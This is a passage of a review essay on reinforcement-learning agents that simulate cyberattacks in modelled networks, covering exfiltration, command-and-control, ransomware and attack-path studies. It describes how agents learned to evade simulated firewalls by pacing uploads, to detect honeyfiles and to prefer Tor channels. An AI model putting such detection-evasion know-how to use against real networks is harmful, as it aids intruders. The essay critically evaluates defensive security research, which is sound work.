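Huang and colleagues liken scale 1 to inexperienced attackers or "smash and grab" operations, and scale 11 to state-backed groups and other experienced attackers, who have more time and more to lose if caught. They cite no data on real attackers to support this comparison and describe the scale values as "experimental in nature". In the exfiltration study, ten months earlier, the same group used scale 1.0 for a neutral attacker and 1.3 for a cautious one. The two studies use different rewards, so their scale values aren't strictly comparable, and none of the values is calibrated against anything outside the model.

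An attacker with plenty of time might learn more about a network than a hurried one by working slowly, but this model does not reward patience. An action carries the same penalty whenever it happens, so an agent gains nothing by waiting and can only be careful by doing less. As a result, the agent representing a well-resourced state finds at most half as many services as the agent representing a novice.

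The model also has no detector. The agent limits its risk by avoiding hosts that people labelled as risky. The researchers assume this leaves fewer traces in the logs, but they did not measure it. The labels are uncertain as well. In their discussion, the researchers give firewalls and VPNs (which provide remote access to a company's network) as examples of high-risk hosts, but security services still carry the lowest penalties, as they did in the exfiltration study.

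*DYNAS* simulates an intrusion detector that keeps a running level of suspicion for each host and responds when that level crosses a threshold, for instance by isolating the host. The paper argues that a fixed penalty per action is not enough, because a defender's reaction depends on what happened earlier, and that an agent can't learn stealth unless it can observe its own footprint. Its agents therefore see each host's current suspicion level and threshold. A real intruder wouldn't, but the researchers point out that authorised testers often do.

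When the detector and other complications were active from the start of training, the three simpler types of agent all earned negative average rewards in all four scenarios. The researchers explain that an untrained agent collects heavy penalties before it reaches anything valuable, so it learns to stop early. When the researchers introduced the defences gradually, every type of agent earned a positive average reward. Huang and colleagues' agents did not face this problem because they could not choose to stop and no defender reacted to them.

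### Evidence from human attackers

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) provides data that could be used to test the link between experience and caution. The data are records of three red-team experiments from July 2024 to March 2025. In each, 19 or 20 skilled people spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network of about 40 machines. Some runs included planted temptations, such as a note pointing to credentials that offered faster access at a higher risk of detection.

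*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 of these attackers, who had filled in questionnaires on risk-taking and other traits beforehand. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on risk-taking used techniques for gaining access and collecting data about three times as much. Risk-taking had no significant effect on the amount of reconnaissance, the behaviour the penalty scale is supposed to control. The paper also reports that expertise did not predict which techniques people used.

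The analysis is only weak evidence against treating experience and caution as the same thing. Its test of expertise measures whether experts produced more recorded activity overall, not whether they favoured different techniques. The activity counts also have 3.64 times the variance that the statistical model assumes. Kim and colleagues write that this makes their tests conservative, but it makes the standard errors too small. The usual correction multiplies them by √3.64, or about 1.9, and neither effect of risk-taking is then statistically significant. The counts also come from an intrusion detector's alerts, so an attacker who set off no alerts would look the same as one who did nothing.

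*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) uses the same series of experiments to estimate a related trait, the dislike of choices with unknown odds. Such choices may be closer to those an intruder faces in an unexplored network.

The nearest thing to a fitted penalty scale comes from Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and works back to the rewards that would explain it. Shinde and Doshi write an attacker's reward as a weighted sum of features,

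R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w₆φ₆(s, a)

where each φ marks whether an action has a certain quality, such as leaving evidence or erasing it, and the weights w are estimated from computer logs. They applied this to six attacks from a US military research exercise, each with between 7 and 55 actions. Two estimation methods ranked the features similarly in five of the six cases, and less certainly in the other.

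The weights don't necessarily show what the attackers wanted. In all six attacks, "discoverability" ranked among the attacker's strongest preferences. This feature marks the downloading of tools, which can leave evidence behind, but the attackers presumably downloaded tools because they needed them, not because they wanted to be found. In one attack, the intruder failed to gain higher privileges or delete a malicious file, and the method treated this as a lack of interest in doing either. A single attack isn't enough to distinguish what an attacker wanted from what they managed to do. The attackers were also red teams targeting individual machines, so the weights don't show how a state-backed group would choose a route through a network.

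Shinde and Doshi suggest using the estimated preferences to train attacking agents in simulation, which would replace a hand-set scale with one based on behaviour. Researchers were still writing such attackers by hand in late 2025. For example, *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) includes a "stealthy" attacker defined by gradual escalation and a long-lasting foothold, traits the researchers chose themselves.

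## How are command-and-control campaigns simulated?

Security tools recognise much malware by its signature, a pattern known from earlier samples. New malware has no known signature, so it can go undetected on a machine. But if people outside the network are directing it, their commands have to reach it. Wang and colleagues at Deloitte and Virginia Tech start their command-and-control study from the observation that this traffic is sometimes the only sign of malware.

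Route Fifty's *New cyber tool learns network behavior to sniff out malware* (2013) describes an early tool, built by researchers at Georgia Tech, that learned a network's normal traffic and looked for command traffic against that background. On live networks, it identified dozens of previously unknown command-and-control domains and hundreds of infected computers.

The Deloitte and Virginia Tech group trained an agent to run a whole command-and-control campaign in a simulator, rather than training a program to detect the traffic. Wang and colleagues presented the study at a conference in 2023 and posted it online in January 2024. They describe it as the first reinforcement-learning study to identify command-and-control channels, but this is true only in a narrow sense. *CyGIL* (2021), a training environment built on emulated networks, already included sending stolen files out over a command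 channel. *Catch Me If You Can*, from February 2023, trained its agents to send data to a command-and-control server. The group mainly added a detailed model of how an attacker sets up the channel and how a firewall might cut it off.

### Three stages and a clock

The agent starts on a host connected to the internet and has to send all the data from two target hosts to a server outside. Each target goes through three stages:

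1. Infection: the agent finds the target and takes it over through a known vulnerability. It can scan only from a host it controls, so it usually has to take over other hosts on the way.
2. Connection: the agent contacts the outside server from the target.
3. Exfiltration: the agent uploads the target's data in parts until none remains.

It has five types of action:

| Action | Stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|
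| Subnet scan | Infection | Reveals hosts in the same subnet and some in neighbouring ones |
| Exploit | Infection | Tries to take over a discovered host |
| Connect | Connection | Tries to reach the outside server from a target |
| Upload | Exfiltration | Sends part of the data, at a fast or a slow rate |
| Sleep | Any | Lets time pass |

In this simulation, each type of action advances a clock by a different amount. The firewall's rules depend on that clock rather than on the number of actions, so sleeping can be the agent's best move. In the group's earlier studies, an agent gained nothing by waiting.

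In an MDP, the next state may depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. For each target, the state includes the time since infection, the data still to be sent, and running totals of connection attempts, upload time and upload volume. These totals fade as time passes. If cₜ is the total of connection attempts at one host after step t, then

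cₜ₊₁ = cₜ × d^τ + 1 if the agent tries to connect from that host

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ × d^τ otherwise

where τ is the clock time that the step took and d is a number slightly below 1. A recent attempt therefore counts for more than an old one.

The published list of state features leaves out the time until the next scheduled firewall update, although an update can cut off a target. The omission probably made little difference, because even the longest sampled campaign was far shorter than the interval between scheduled updates. The time pressure in the model came almost entirely from updates that the agent provoked.

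### A firewall that reacts

Traffic to the outside server must pass every firewall on the shortest route out of the network, and each firewall may block a connection attempt at random. A firewall also makes an emergency update if a host tries to connect too often, uploads too much within a set period, or spends too long uploading within that period. After any update, hosts that were already infected can no longer connect or upload, but hosts infected later can, because the researchers assume that the attacker adapts to the new settings.

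In this model, the firewall's response depends on what the agent has done so far. This is a clear advance on the 2021 model, in which a firewall was a fixed obstacle that lowered a reward or a chance of success. But the simulated firewall also represents a monitoring system and the staff who would respond to an alert.

### What the agent earns and loses

For each target, the rewards are:

| Event | Points |
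|---|---|
| Discovering the target | 1,000 |
| Exploiting it | 1,000 |
| Connecting it to the outside server | 1,000 |
| Uploading all its data | 1,000 in total, paid in parts |
| Bonus when the upload is complete | 10,000 |
| Detection during exfiltration | Minus everything earned on that host |

Each action also carries a penalty of 1 to 6 points, depending on the services running on the host, as in the exfiltration study.

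Suppose the agent has earned 3,500 points by discovering, exploiting and connecting a target and uploading half its data. If the firewall now detects the upload, the agent loses all 3,500 points and the simulator isolates the host. Losing all the points removes the incentive for quick, careless theft. With a fixed penalty of 2,000 points, the agent would have kept 1,500 and might have learned that such a theft was worthwhile.

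An agent that is detected on one target is at most slightly worse off than if it had ignored that target. It loses the rewards it gained there and incurs small penalties for its actions, but it keeps its rewards from the other target. The agent therefore has little reason to leave a risky target alone, whereas a real intruder caught on one machine might lose the whole operation.

The rewards for each stage also guide the agent through the campaign in the right order. Ondřej and colleagues gave their exfiltration agents much less guidance, awarding 100 points only when the data reached the outside server and deducting 1 point per step and 10 for each failed action. Their network had only two subnets of five hosts each. With so little guidance, an agent would probably struggle to find any complete campaign among 1,444 hosts.

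### One hundred sampled campaigns

A script generated the network, which had 101 subnets and 1,444 hosts. The agent had two targets, one running Windows and the other Linux, and could not reach either directly from its starting subnet. Wang and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 5 million iterations and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The average reward levelled off within 10,000 episodes.

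Those repeated runs make this study more reliable than the group's earlier ones. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security and judged that 44 had not properly examined how results vary between training runs. They recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims.

The researchers then sampled 100 campaigns from a trained agent. In 78 of them, it sent out all the data from both targets. In the remaining 22, it succeeded with one target and the firewall blocked the other. An average campaign took 107 steps and earned 25,824 points.

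A complete success on one target is worth 14,000 points before costs, so success on both is worth 28,000. If a blocked target were always worth nothing, the expected average would be

0.78 × 28,000 + 0.22 × 14,000 = 24,920

The reported average is about 900 points higher, and even the worst campaign earned 15,762. The agent therefore seems to have kept some points on the blocked targets. The most likely explanation is that the firewall usually blocked them at the connection stage, before any upload. The agent would then keep the 2,000 points for discovering and exploiting a blocked host, and the expected average would be 25,360. Smaller rewards missing from the published table may account for the remaining difference, since the best campaign earned 28,859 points, more than the table allows.

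Connection attempts fail at random, with a probability the researchers chose, and too many attempts trigger the firewall. If most of the 22 failures happened this way, the 78% success rate partly depends on that probability.

The size of the network is also a poor guide to the difficulty of the route. After the researchers removed unnecessary actions from the best campaign, the infection stage took five steps (two scans and three exploits). Only one host lay between the starting point and the targets. In a typical successful campaign, about half the steps were connecting, uploading or waiting, and many of the others were unnecessary, such as exploiting hosts that did not matter.

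### Discovery, or the solution to a written rule?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent can complete the campaign "without getting detected by firewalls", which it did in 78 campaigns in 100. In those campaigns, the agent had learned to stay under the simulated alarm's fixed thresholds by spacing out its uploads.

In this part of the task, the agent learned over 5 million iterations where the researchers had set a few fixed firewall limits. The firewall did not adapt to the agent's behavior. The agent could see its own running totals, and it lost thousands of points if it exceeded a limit while uploading. Anyone with the firewall's settings could have worked out a suitable schedule with arithmetic.

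The agent did not have those settings, however, and had to infer the limits while also finding its way to two targets and dividing its time between them. This is a modest kind of discovery, and it would be more valuable in a network where many different alarms interacted, because nobody could then calculate the best schedule by hand. With a single set of limits, the researchers could have compared the agent with a simple program that followed the shortest route and uploaded as fast as the rule allowed, but they report no such comparison.

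The researchers suggest that firewalls check for regular upload patterns as well as large totals, because their agent uploaded at a regular pace. The suggestion is reasonable, but the agent's behaviour is weak evidence for it. The best schedule against fixed limits naturally repeats itself, and a different rule would have produced a different pattern. The study also had no data on how real intruders time their uploads. The researchers did not add the proposed check to the firewall and retrain the agent, which would have shown how much the check helped.

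Agents that learn against a fixed opponent often do badly when the opponent changes. McFadden and colleagues showed this with defending agents in a small simulated network, where a perfect score is zero. Agents trained against an attacker that headed straight for the most important server averaged −19 against that attacker and −104 against one that wandered through the network first. Of the 66 papers they reviewed, 36 did not fully deal with change over time, most often because the opponent's behaviour was fixed.

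*DYNAS*, published in October 2026, partly fixes this on the attacking side. It varies the alert thresholds so that an agent can't memorise one set, and it adds scanning errors and services that temporarily disappear. However, its agents can see the thresholds, so they don't have to infer them.

### A second channel to the outside

In February 2024 the group published a follow-up, *Discovering Command and Control (C2) Channels on Tor and Public Networks* (Wang, Redino and colleagues, 2024). It addresses two simplifications in the first model, which had only one communication channel and assumed that a connection would stay open once made.

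The new channel is Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through a series of volunteers' computers. *Exposing the Rat in the Tunnel* (Dodia, AlSabah and colleagues, 2022) reports that hundreds of known malware programs use Tor to hide and to make their command servers harder to shut down. It argues against simply blocking Tor, because many people depend on it for online freedom and privacy.

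In the follow-up model, Tor is slower than an ordinary connection and harder to set up, but its probability of dropping during an upload is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The penalty for detection is 1,000 points on Tor and 2,000 on the ordinary channel. The network is much smaller, with nine subnets, and the researchers trained the agent on two targets separately. In 100 sampled campaigns against each target, it sent out all the data 69 times. In the first study, counting each target separately, the agent had succeeded 178 times out of 200, or 89%. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the decline dropped connections caused, but the first model's assumption of a permanent connection clearly made the task easier.

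Successful campaigns averaged 2.6 connection attempts through Tor and 1.3 through the ordinary channel. Wang and colleagues attribute the agent's initial choice of Tor to its extra anonymity, but the agent was responding only to the lower chance of losing the connection and the smaller penalty for detection that the researchers had set for Tor.

The reported rewards also don't match the published table. A successful campaign should earn 14,000 points before deductions, as in the first study, but the average was 10,068, with a standard deviation of 308. Deducting 6 points for each of the 297 steps in an average campaign would account for less than 1,800 points of the difference. The simulator may have awarded far fewer points for the early stages than the table lists.

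### Ransomware and decoy files

The group's next simulated campaign ended instead with ransomware, malware that makes files unreadable until the victim pays. In *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning in Red Teaming for Advanced Ransomware Attack Simulations* (June 2024), Wang, Redino and colleagues trained agents to encrypt an organisation's most valuable machines. A 2020 simulator had applied reinforcement learning to ransomware on a single machine, with just 11 states and 16 actions.

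Security professionals designed the network with some deliberate weaknesses. It had 152 hosts in 22 subnets, and 14 of the hosts were sensitive. The defences included honeyfiles, which are decoys that raise an alarm if anyone alters them, and 23 hosts had them at the start. The agent could scan a subnet, exploit a host, scan a host's files for decoys, or encrypt a host.

Defenders isolate an encrypted host after a delay, or immediately if a honeyfile raises an alarm. The campaign ends when defenders have flagged or isolated more than three hosts. The agent therefore has to choose between encrypting what it has already found and exploring further for something more valuable.

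It earned 10 points for discovering a host, 10 for exploiting it and 50 for encrypting it, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for a sensitive host. The full reward was

r = r⁺ − ρ r⁻

where r⁺ is the sum of those gains, r⁻ is a cost of 1 to 6 points for each action, and ρ is the penalty scale. The researchers trained one PPO agent at each of three scales: 1, 5 and 20.

By the end of training, the least cautious agent encrypted over 12 hosts per campaign, and the most cautious just over five. At every scale, the agents encrypted five sensitive hosts, each with the full 1,000-point bonus, in more than 90% of sampled campaigns. The rewards explain both results. Exploiting and encrypting an ordinary host earns 60 points. The penalty for those two actions is between 2 and 12 points at a scale of 1, so the host is worth taking, but between 40 and 240 at a scale of 20, so it usually isn't. The bonus for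 a sensitive host outweighs the penalty at all three scales. The most cautious agent mainly gave up targets of little value, so a defender trying to protect the most important machines would learn much the same from all three agents.

One of the five hosts provided printing and network configuration. Its importance came from a value the researchers had assigned beforehand, whereas the print server in the crown-jewel study was important because of its connections.

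### What happened when the decoys moved

The researchers then changed the defences in response to the agent and trained it again, which the command-and-control study had not done. Before retraining, they put new honeyfiles on the five hosts and tested the old agent at a penalty scale of 1.

| Average per campaign | Original network | New honeyfiles, old agent | New honeyfiles, retrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
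| Reward | 4,818 | −197 | 2,996 |
| Steps | 200 | 109 | 172 |
| Hosts compromised | 39.2 | 26.0 | 29.2 |
| Hosts encrypted | 10.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The new decoys almost stopped the old agent. After retraining, it recovered about 62% of its original reward and encrypted about half as many hosts as before. It had learned to check sensitive hosts for decoys before encrypting them. In the published example, it took over and checked all five sensitive hosts before encrypting any. Its results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1,126 points compared with 356 on the original network.

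This is better evidence of adaptation than a single trained policy could provide. It also shows why a defence should be tested against a retrained attacker. Against the old agent alone, the honeyfiles would have looked almost completely effective. But the size of the recovery depends on the 0.8 probability that a file scan revealed honeyfiles, which is another number that people chose. If scans had never revealed them, checking would have been useless, and the decoys would probably have remained far more effective.

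*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites research by Vetterl and Clayton showing that small differences in how decoy machines communicate can reveal them to attackers. It is therefore realistic that attackers could recognise a decoy, but the research does not support a figure of 0.8 for decoy files.

Wang and colleagues proposed that defenders place decoys dynamically, and others have since trained agents for similar defenses. *FOE-Dreamer*'s agent learns when and where to deploy decoys. In *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026) trained agents to redirect an attacker's traffic to imitation power-grid equipment.

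### A year-long campaign against patching

More recently, *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much longer campaign, covering a year in a network of 100 hosts. Vulnerabilities appear on the dates when they became public in 2020. The attacker can steal login credentials, keep its access after a repair, steal or destroy data, and disable machines. The defender has limited time for repairs and prioritizes either the most severe flaws, the most important machines, or the best-connected machines.

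The researchers based two attackers on published intelligence about real hacking groups, APT41 and APT28. The first tries to steal or destroy data on at least three database machines, and the second to put three of them out of action. Each faced a layered network and a tree-shaped one. With the defender working at its fastest rate, the attackers succeeded in these percentages of campaigns:

| Defender's priority | APT41, layered | APT41, tree | APT28, layered | APT28, tree |
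|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Important machines | 3 | 0 | 81 | 57 |
| Severe flaws | 83 | 72 | 94 | 90 |
| Well-connected machines | 92 | 81 | 99 | 95 |

Repairing machines in order of importance worked best in every case. It worked much better against the attacker modelled on APT41, which needed several successful actions on each database machine, than against the other attacker, which needed only one.

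The comparison favours that priority to some extent. The attacker earns more for actions near sensitive machines, and the best defender repairs the machines that the simulator rates as important, so both sides largely focus on the same machines. Della Penna and colleagues acknowledge that they reward the attacker for targeting critical machines, and argue that real groups with specific goals also target them. The attacker also trained without a defender, for 1,000 simulated years, and faced one only in testing. This could matter, because the agent in the ransomware study recovered much of its performance once it had trained against the new defences. An attacker trained against a defender that protected the databases first might do better than 3%.

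*VulnGym* also leaves out communication with an outside server, the part of a campaign that the command-and-control study modelled most closely. The attacker in *VulnGym* steals data in a single action, which creates no traffic for a defender to notice.

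## Do the learned paths hold on real networks, and do they help defenders?

Every path described so far comes from a model of a network. A defender who acts on such a path runs four risks: the agent may have had information that an intruder would lack, the model may have been inaccurate, the network may have changed since training, and defenders may respond to a real attack in ways the agent never encountered.

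### An attacker who knows too much

In the group's MDPs, the agent sees the whole network, which no real intruder does. Gangupantulu and colleagues accepted this in 2021 because partially observable models (POMDPs) didn't scale, and because an agent that knows more than a real intruder gives a worst-case view that errs towards false alarms. Of the 12 studies in Cody's 2022 survey table, 11 used fully observable MDPs.

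POMDPs scale poorly to larger networks because the agent needs a belief, which gives a probability for every state the network might be in. If each of the invented firm's five hosts may or may not run each of five services, there are 2²⁵ combinations. A complete belief is then a list of about 34 million probabilities, and every scan changes it.

The worst-case argument also has a sound core. Let V_full be the highest expected reward that an attacker can achieve with full information, and V_partial the highest with only what scans reveal. Then

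V_partial ≤ V_full

because the fully informed attacker could ignore the extra information and do whatever the other attacker does. A defender who makes V_full small has therefore dealt with less informed intruders too, at least within the model.

But the inequality applies to the best possible attackers, and a trained agent may not be one. In the exfiltration study, the agents with low penalties missed a route that would have earned them more. Similarly, when McFadden and colleagues trained agents to disguise malware from a detector, agents that could see the detector's internal state did not reliably do better over 20 training runs than agents that couldn't.

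The inequality also compares only rewards, so a less informed intruder may still take a different route. In the invented firm, a fully informed intruder goes from the web server to the print server and then to the payroll database. An intruder who doesn't know about the print server's connection may take over the workstation first and explore from there. A firm that watches only the route its agent prefers could miss this second intruder, who does worse on average.

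### Agents that have to scan

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) compares five versions of PPO on simulated networks of five to eight hosts. Each episode used a new network whose hosts had different operating systems, services and processes, and the agent had to gain full control of two sensitive hosts. Each observation contained only the result of the latest action, so earlier scan results disappeared. Observations also did not distinguish a service that a scan had failed to find from one the agent had never looked for.

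The five versions differed in what they could remember:

| Memory | Training steps to converge | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | Spread its actions fairly evenly over every type |
| The last few observations | 4 million | Scan a little, but try exploits one after another |
| A running record of everything found | 1 million | Scan, then choose an attack that fits |
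| A learned summary (LSTM) | 4 million | Scan, but take nearly twice as many steps |
| Learned attention to past observations (Transformer-XL) | 2 million | Skip scanning and try everything |

The researchers tried 250 combinations of training settings for each version, so that none would lose because of poor tuning, and repeated the final training five times. The version with the running record did best. Like a tester's notes, the record keeps what the agent has found, such as a host's operating system, available for the rest of the episode.

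Three versions, including the one that never scanned, finished in 15 to 20 steps on average. Guessing was competitive because the networks were so simple. With two operating systems and two services, a host has four possible exploits, of which one works. An agent that tries them in turn needs 2.5 attempts on average and loses 3 points for each, or 7.5 in total. An agent that runs two scans at 1 point each and then uses the right exploit loses 5. Leaving aside random failures, scanning saves 2.5 points on a host worth up to 100. On a network with hundreds of possible exploits, guessing would lose far more points and probably set off alarms.

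In later models from the Deloitte and Virginia Tech group, agents also have to scan. But they trained for thousands of episodes on one unchanging network, so they could learn by repetition what an intruder would have to scan to find.

### Tying the model to the network

Even if the agent has exactly the information an intruder would have, its path is only as good as its model of the network. Cody calls this the grounding problem, meaning that an agent's representation of the world has to connect to the system where people will use its results. Cody's reference model divides that connection into four layers.

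| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Real network processes | The network, and the tools or people that observe it and act on it |
| Attack-graph generation | Working out which machines can reach each other, choosing a type of graph and building it |
| MDP construction | Adding success probabilities, rewards, terrain, an attacker's abilities and a goal |
| Machine learning | Training the agent, and possibly teaching it to learn new tasks faster |

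The generic, terrain, adversary and task MDPs described earlier all belong to MDP construction.

Two feedback loops connect these layers. In the short loop, the agent acts on the MDP, receives a reward and improves. In the long loop, the agent's results lead to action on the real network, and the outcome changes the model. The group's experiments ran only the short loop, which can repeat millions of times without anyone discovering that a connection in the model doesn't exist in the real network.

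Some parts of a model are closer to reality than others. In the invented firm, a scan can confirm that the workstation accepts connections from the print server, but not that touching an authentication service should carry a 5-point penalty. Cody suggests looking at the ratio of human-added information to information observed through the network. Neither a high nor a low ratio is best for every purpose, since without added information the agent would have no particular attacker to imitate. But an accurate scan gives less support to a path that depends more on added numbers.

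Errors can also enter when people translate the agent's chosen vertices into actions on real machines, and Cody notes that published studies give little detail on how they do this. The login-session rules in the crown-jewel study are an example. The reference model helps locate such problems but, as Cody acknowledges, doesn't solve them.

### How much a wrong assumption can cost

Some errors, such as those in the CVSS-based success probabilities, matter little because the attacker can retry. Others are harmful and hard to spot. McFadden and colleagues ran an experiment with the defending agents described earlier, whose perfect score is zero, and varied only which side moved first in each round.

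| Order in training | Score with attacker first | Score with defender first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 |

Each kind of agent did well under the turn order it had trained with, but the agents that had always moved first did about four times as badly when the attacker moved first. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, so more careful modelling could not have identified a correct order.

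The same researchers tested agents that look for flaws in web applications. On sites without input filtering, agents trained only on such sites and agents trained on a mixture of sites both found 89% of the flaws. On sites with filtering, the first group found 30% and the second found 41%. Testing only on unfiltered sites would have missed this difference and given both groups a success rate more than twice what they achieved on filtered sites.

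In another test by McFadden and colleagues, separating features that the agent's state had lumped together raised the share of flaws found from 75% to 85%. They call the improvements significant, but the difference is about 1.1 standard errors by their published intervals, so chance could easily explain it. None of these agents searched for attack paths. The experiments support general caution about simulated security results but don't show how large the error is in any particular path.

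### Learning one network by heart

An agent trained and tested on the same network may have memorised it. Simon and colleagues demonstrated this with their best version of PPO by training some agents on just four networks, one of each size from five to eight hosts, and others on a new network in every episode. The first group converged after 250,000 steps and averaged 195 points on their four networks, but failed badly on 100 new ones. The second group averaged 167 points on both familiar and new networks.

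The agent scores lower because its policy is more general. An agent that already knows what each host runs has little need to scan or guess, and the researchers describe its policy as a kind of lookup table. Consistent with this, Ondřej and colleagues later found that exfiltration agents failed when only the addresses changed.

Memorising a network is acceptable if the agent never has to work on another one. A company that wants the attack paths through its current network can train an agent on a model of that network, use it to search for paths, and then discard it. The group's studies all fit this pattern. But the company can't assume that the paths or the agent will still be good after it moves some servers.

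How soon the learned paths go out of date depends on how fast people can rebuild the model. Cody considers outdated paths a minor concern for largely static company networks and for offline analysis. If a program refreshed the attack graph every 30 seconds, even minute-to-minute changes such as employees connecting through a VPN might not matter. But people can't update the hand-set parts of the model that often, so detailed modelling becomes the bottleneck when a network changes quickly. Cody expects this to be a serious problem where software reconfigures the network or where many small devices join and leave.

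An agent that could handle unfamiliar networks would avoid the rebuilding. *NASimJax*, from some of the same researchers as the 2025 comparison, is the largest test of that idea discussed here. Its simulator generates networks of 16, 26 or 40 hosts, runs up to 80 times faster than its predecessor, and lets an agent train for up to a billion steps. On the 40-host networks, PPO solved about 15% of the test cases and PQN, a relative of DQN, solved about 37%. The researchers write that neither result amounts to a meaningful policy.

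Those figures come from agents that trained on randomly drawn networks, and the choice of training networks mattered a great deal. With 26 hosts and densely connected training networks, random selection gave average solve rates of 29% for ordinary PPO and 19% for PPO with a learned memory. Methods that returned to networks where the agent still had something to learn stayed above 90% when combined with that memory. With 40 hosts and dense training networks, two such methods reached about 72% and 55%. Training on sparsely connected networks worked best at both sizes, even when the test networks were denser, probably because the agent met short attack paths before long ones.

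The learned memory raised solve rates at almost every setting, although it had done poorly in the 2025 comparison. The two results are compatible because the memory had to replace the running record of discoveries in 2025, while the agent had both in 2026.

The Deloitte and Virginia Tech group's agent coped with 1,444 hosts, 36 times as many as in these tests, but it had trained on that same network. The number of hosts in a study is therefore little help in predicting how an agent would perform on a network it had never seen. *NASimJax* also has limits. Its generalisation test varied only how densely the subnets were connected, its generator guaranteed that every network had a solution, and nothing in the simulator could detect the agent. The researchers recorded whether an agent succeeded but did not assess the quality of its paths.

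Another approach is to change what the agent sees. In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction* (2024), Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment began with a POMDP. According to Simon and colleagues, Terranova's team found that standard algorithms struggled when much of the network was hidden, so they added a history of facts such as which vulnerabilities the agent had already exploited. This resembles the running record that later did best in the 2025 comparison. *NASimJax* describes the team's 2025 follow-up as using neural networks whose output does not depend on the number or order of hosts, with scenarios built from vulnerability databases and scanner output. This addresses both generalisation and grounding, since the agent doesn't need a fixed list of hosts and a scanner can supply the description of a new network.

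### From simulators to running machines

*Automated Cyber Defence* describes a simulated network as a program that moves between defined states, and an emulated network as a group of connected virtual machines. A simulator decides whether an exploit succeeds by drawing a random number, whereas in an emulator the exploit has to work against real software.

Most research uses one of three simulators. NASim, the Network Attack Simulator by Schwartz and Kurniawati, simulates a penetration test from the first scan to full control of the sensitive hosts. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim focuses on how an attacker moves between machines and gains privileges after a break-in. CybORG puts attacking and defending agents in the same network. Two extensions of NASim, NASimEmu and PenGym, connect it to virtual machines so that researchers can train an agent in simulation and then try it on running software.

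Training on the virtual machines from the start would take too long. If every action took one second, the 850,000 steps of the 2021 firewall study would take about ten days, and a billion steps would take 32 years. Simon and colleagues add that someone would have to restore all the machines after each episode.

There is little evidence that agents trained in simulation work outside it. The 2023 review found only one attacking agent that had done so. Maeda and Mimura's agent worked on actual software in a test network, but it had no representation of the network's structure, so its success is weak evidence that a path through 26 or 1,444 modelled hosts would work on a real network. *NASimJax* leaves transfer to NASimEmu, PenGym and company networks as an open question, and notes that earlier work with NASimEmu and PenGym typically went up to 16 hosts.

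A successful transfer to an emulated network would show that the attack steps work roughly as the simulator assumes. But the emulated network is built from a description of the real one, so the test would not reveal a firewall rule that the description left out.

### Eleven recurring weaknesses

The review by McFadden and colleagues suggests how common these problems are. They started with 1,603 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security and kept 66, published from 2018 to 2025. Each paper they kept had to come from a leading venue or average more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers checked every one of these papers for 11 weaknesses and agreed on 81.5% of their judgements before discussing the rest.

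| Weakness | Papers that clearly have it | Papers that partly have it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
| Training settings missing | 21 | 24 |
| No proper analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Partial observability left unaddressed | 20 | 20 |
| MDP not fully specified | 4 | 35 |
| Change over time left unaddressed | 23 | 13 |
| Gains may come from the set-up and not the learned policy | 15 | 18 |
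| Use of reinforcement learning poorly justified | 8 | 21 |
| Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 |
| MDP doesn't match the security task | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 |

Every paper had at least two of these weaknesses, and the average was 5.8. The most common weakness, found in 71.2% of papers, was a lack of evidence that the policy had converged.

Both headline figures include partial cases. Counting only clear cases, papers average about three weaknesses each, and the most common, found in 58% of papers, is the failure to analyze variation between runs. The record is poor on either count, particularly because the researchers selected influential papers and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

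Six of the 66 papers are about penetration testing, including the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues, Maeda and Mimura's work, and the cyber-terrain paper, the only one from the Deloitte and Virginia Tech group. McFadden and colleagues withheld the scores for individual papers to keep the review constructive, and the appendix breaks down the results by weakness rather than field, so readers can't tell whether penetration-testing papers did better or worse than the rest.

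Still, every paper had at least two weaknesses, so the cyber-terrain paper must too. Reasonable guesses are its lack of repeated training runs and its assumption of full observability. The group's command-and-control study repeated its training five times, so it would probably have scored better on variation between runs.

### When the other side adapts

Even if an attack path exists and the network hasn't changed, the attack can still fail because defenders notice it and react. Attackers adapt too, so a defence that blocks today's path can fail when they look for another.

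Shin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *The Illusion of Optimal Defense*, presented at an AAAI symposium. Their graph has 1,110 vertices, each an attack technique such as phishing, and 6,653 links for moves between techniques that appear in 1,031 reports on real attackers. An attacker starts with one of 12 techniques for getting in and tries to reach the one that encrypts a victim's data. Researchers had already calculated that a defender must block at least 25 techniques to cut every route, and had chosen the best sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 for defenders who can block only that many.

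Shin and colleagues ran two attackers against each defence 1,000 times. One picked moves at random, favouring those common in the reports. The other used Q-learning, a simpler relative of DQN that keeps its value estimates in a table, and it kept what it learned between attempts. The learning attacker succeeded more often at every budget below 25, and neither attacker succeeded at 25.

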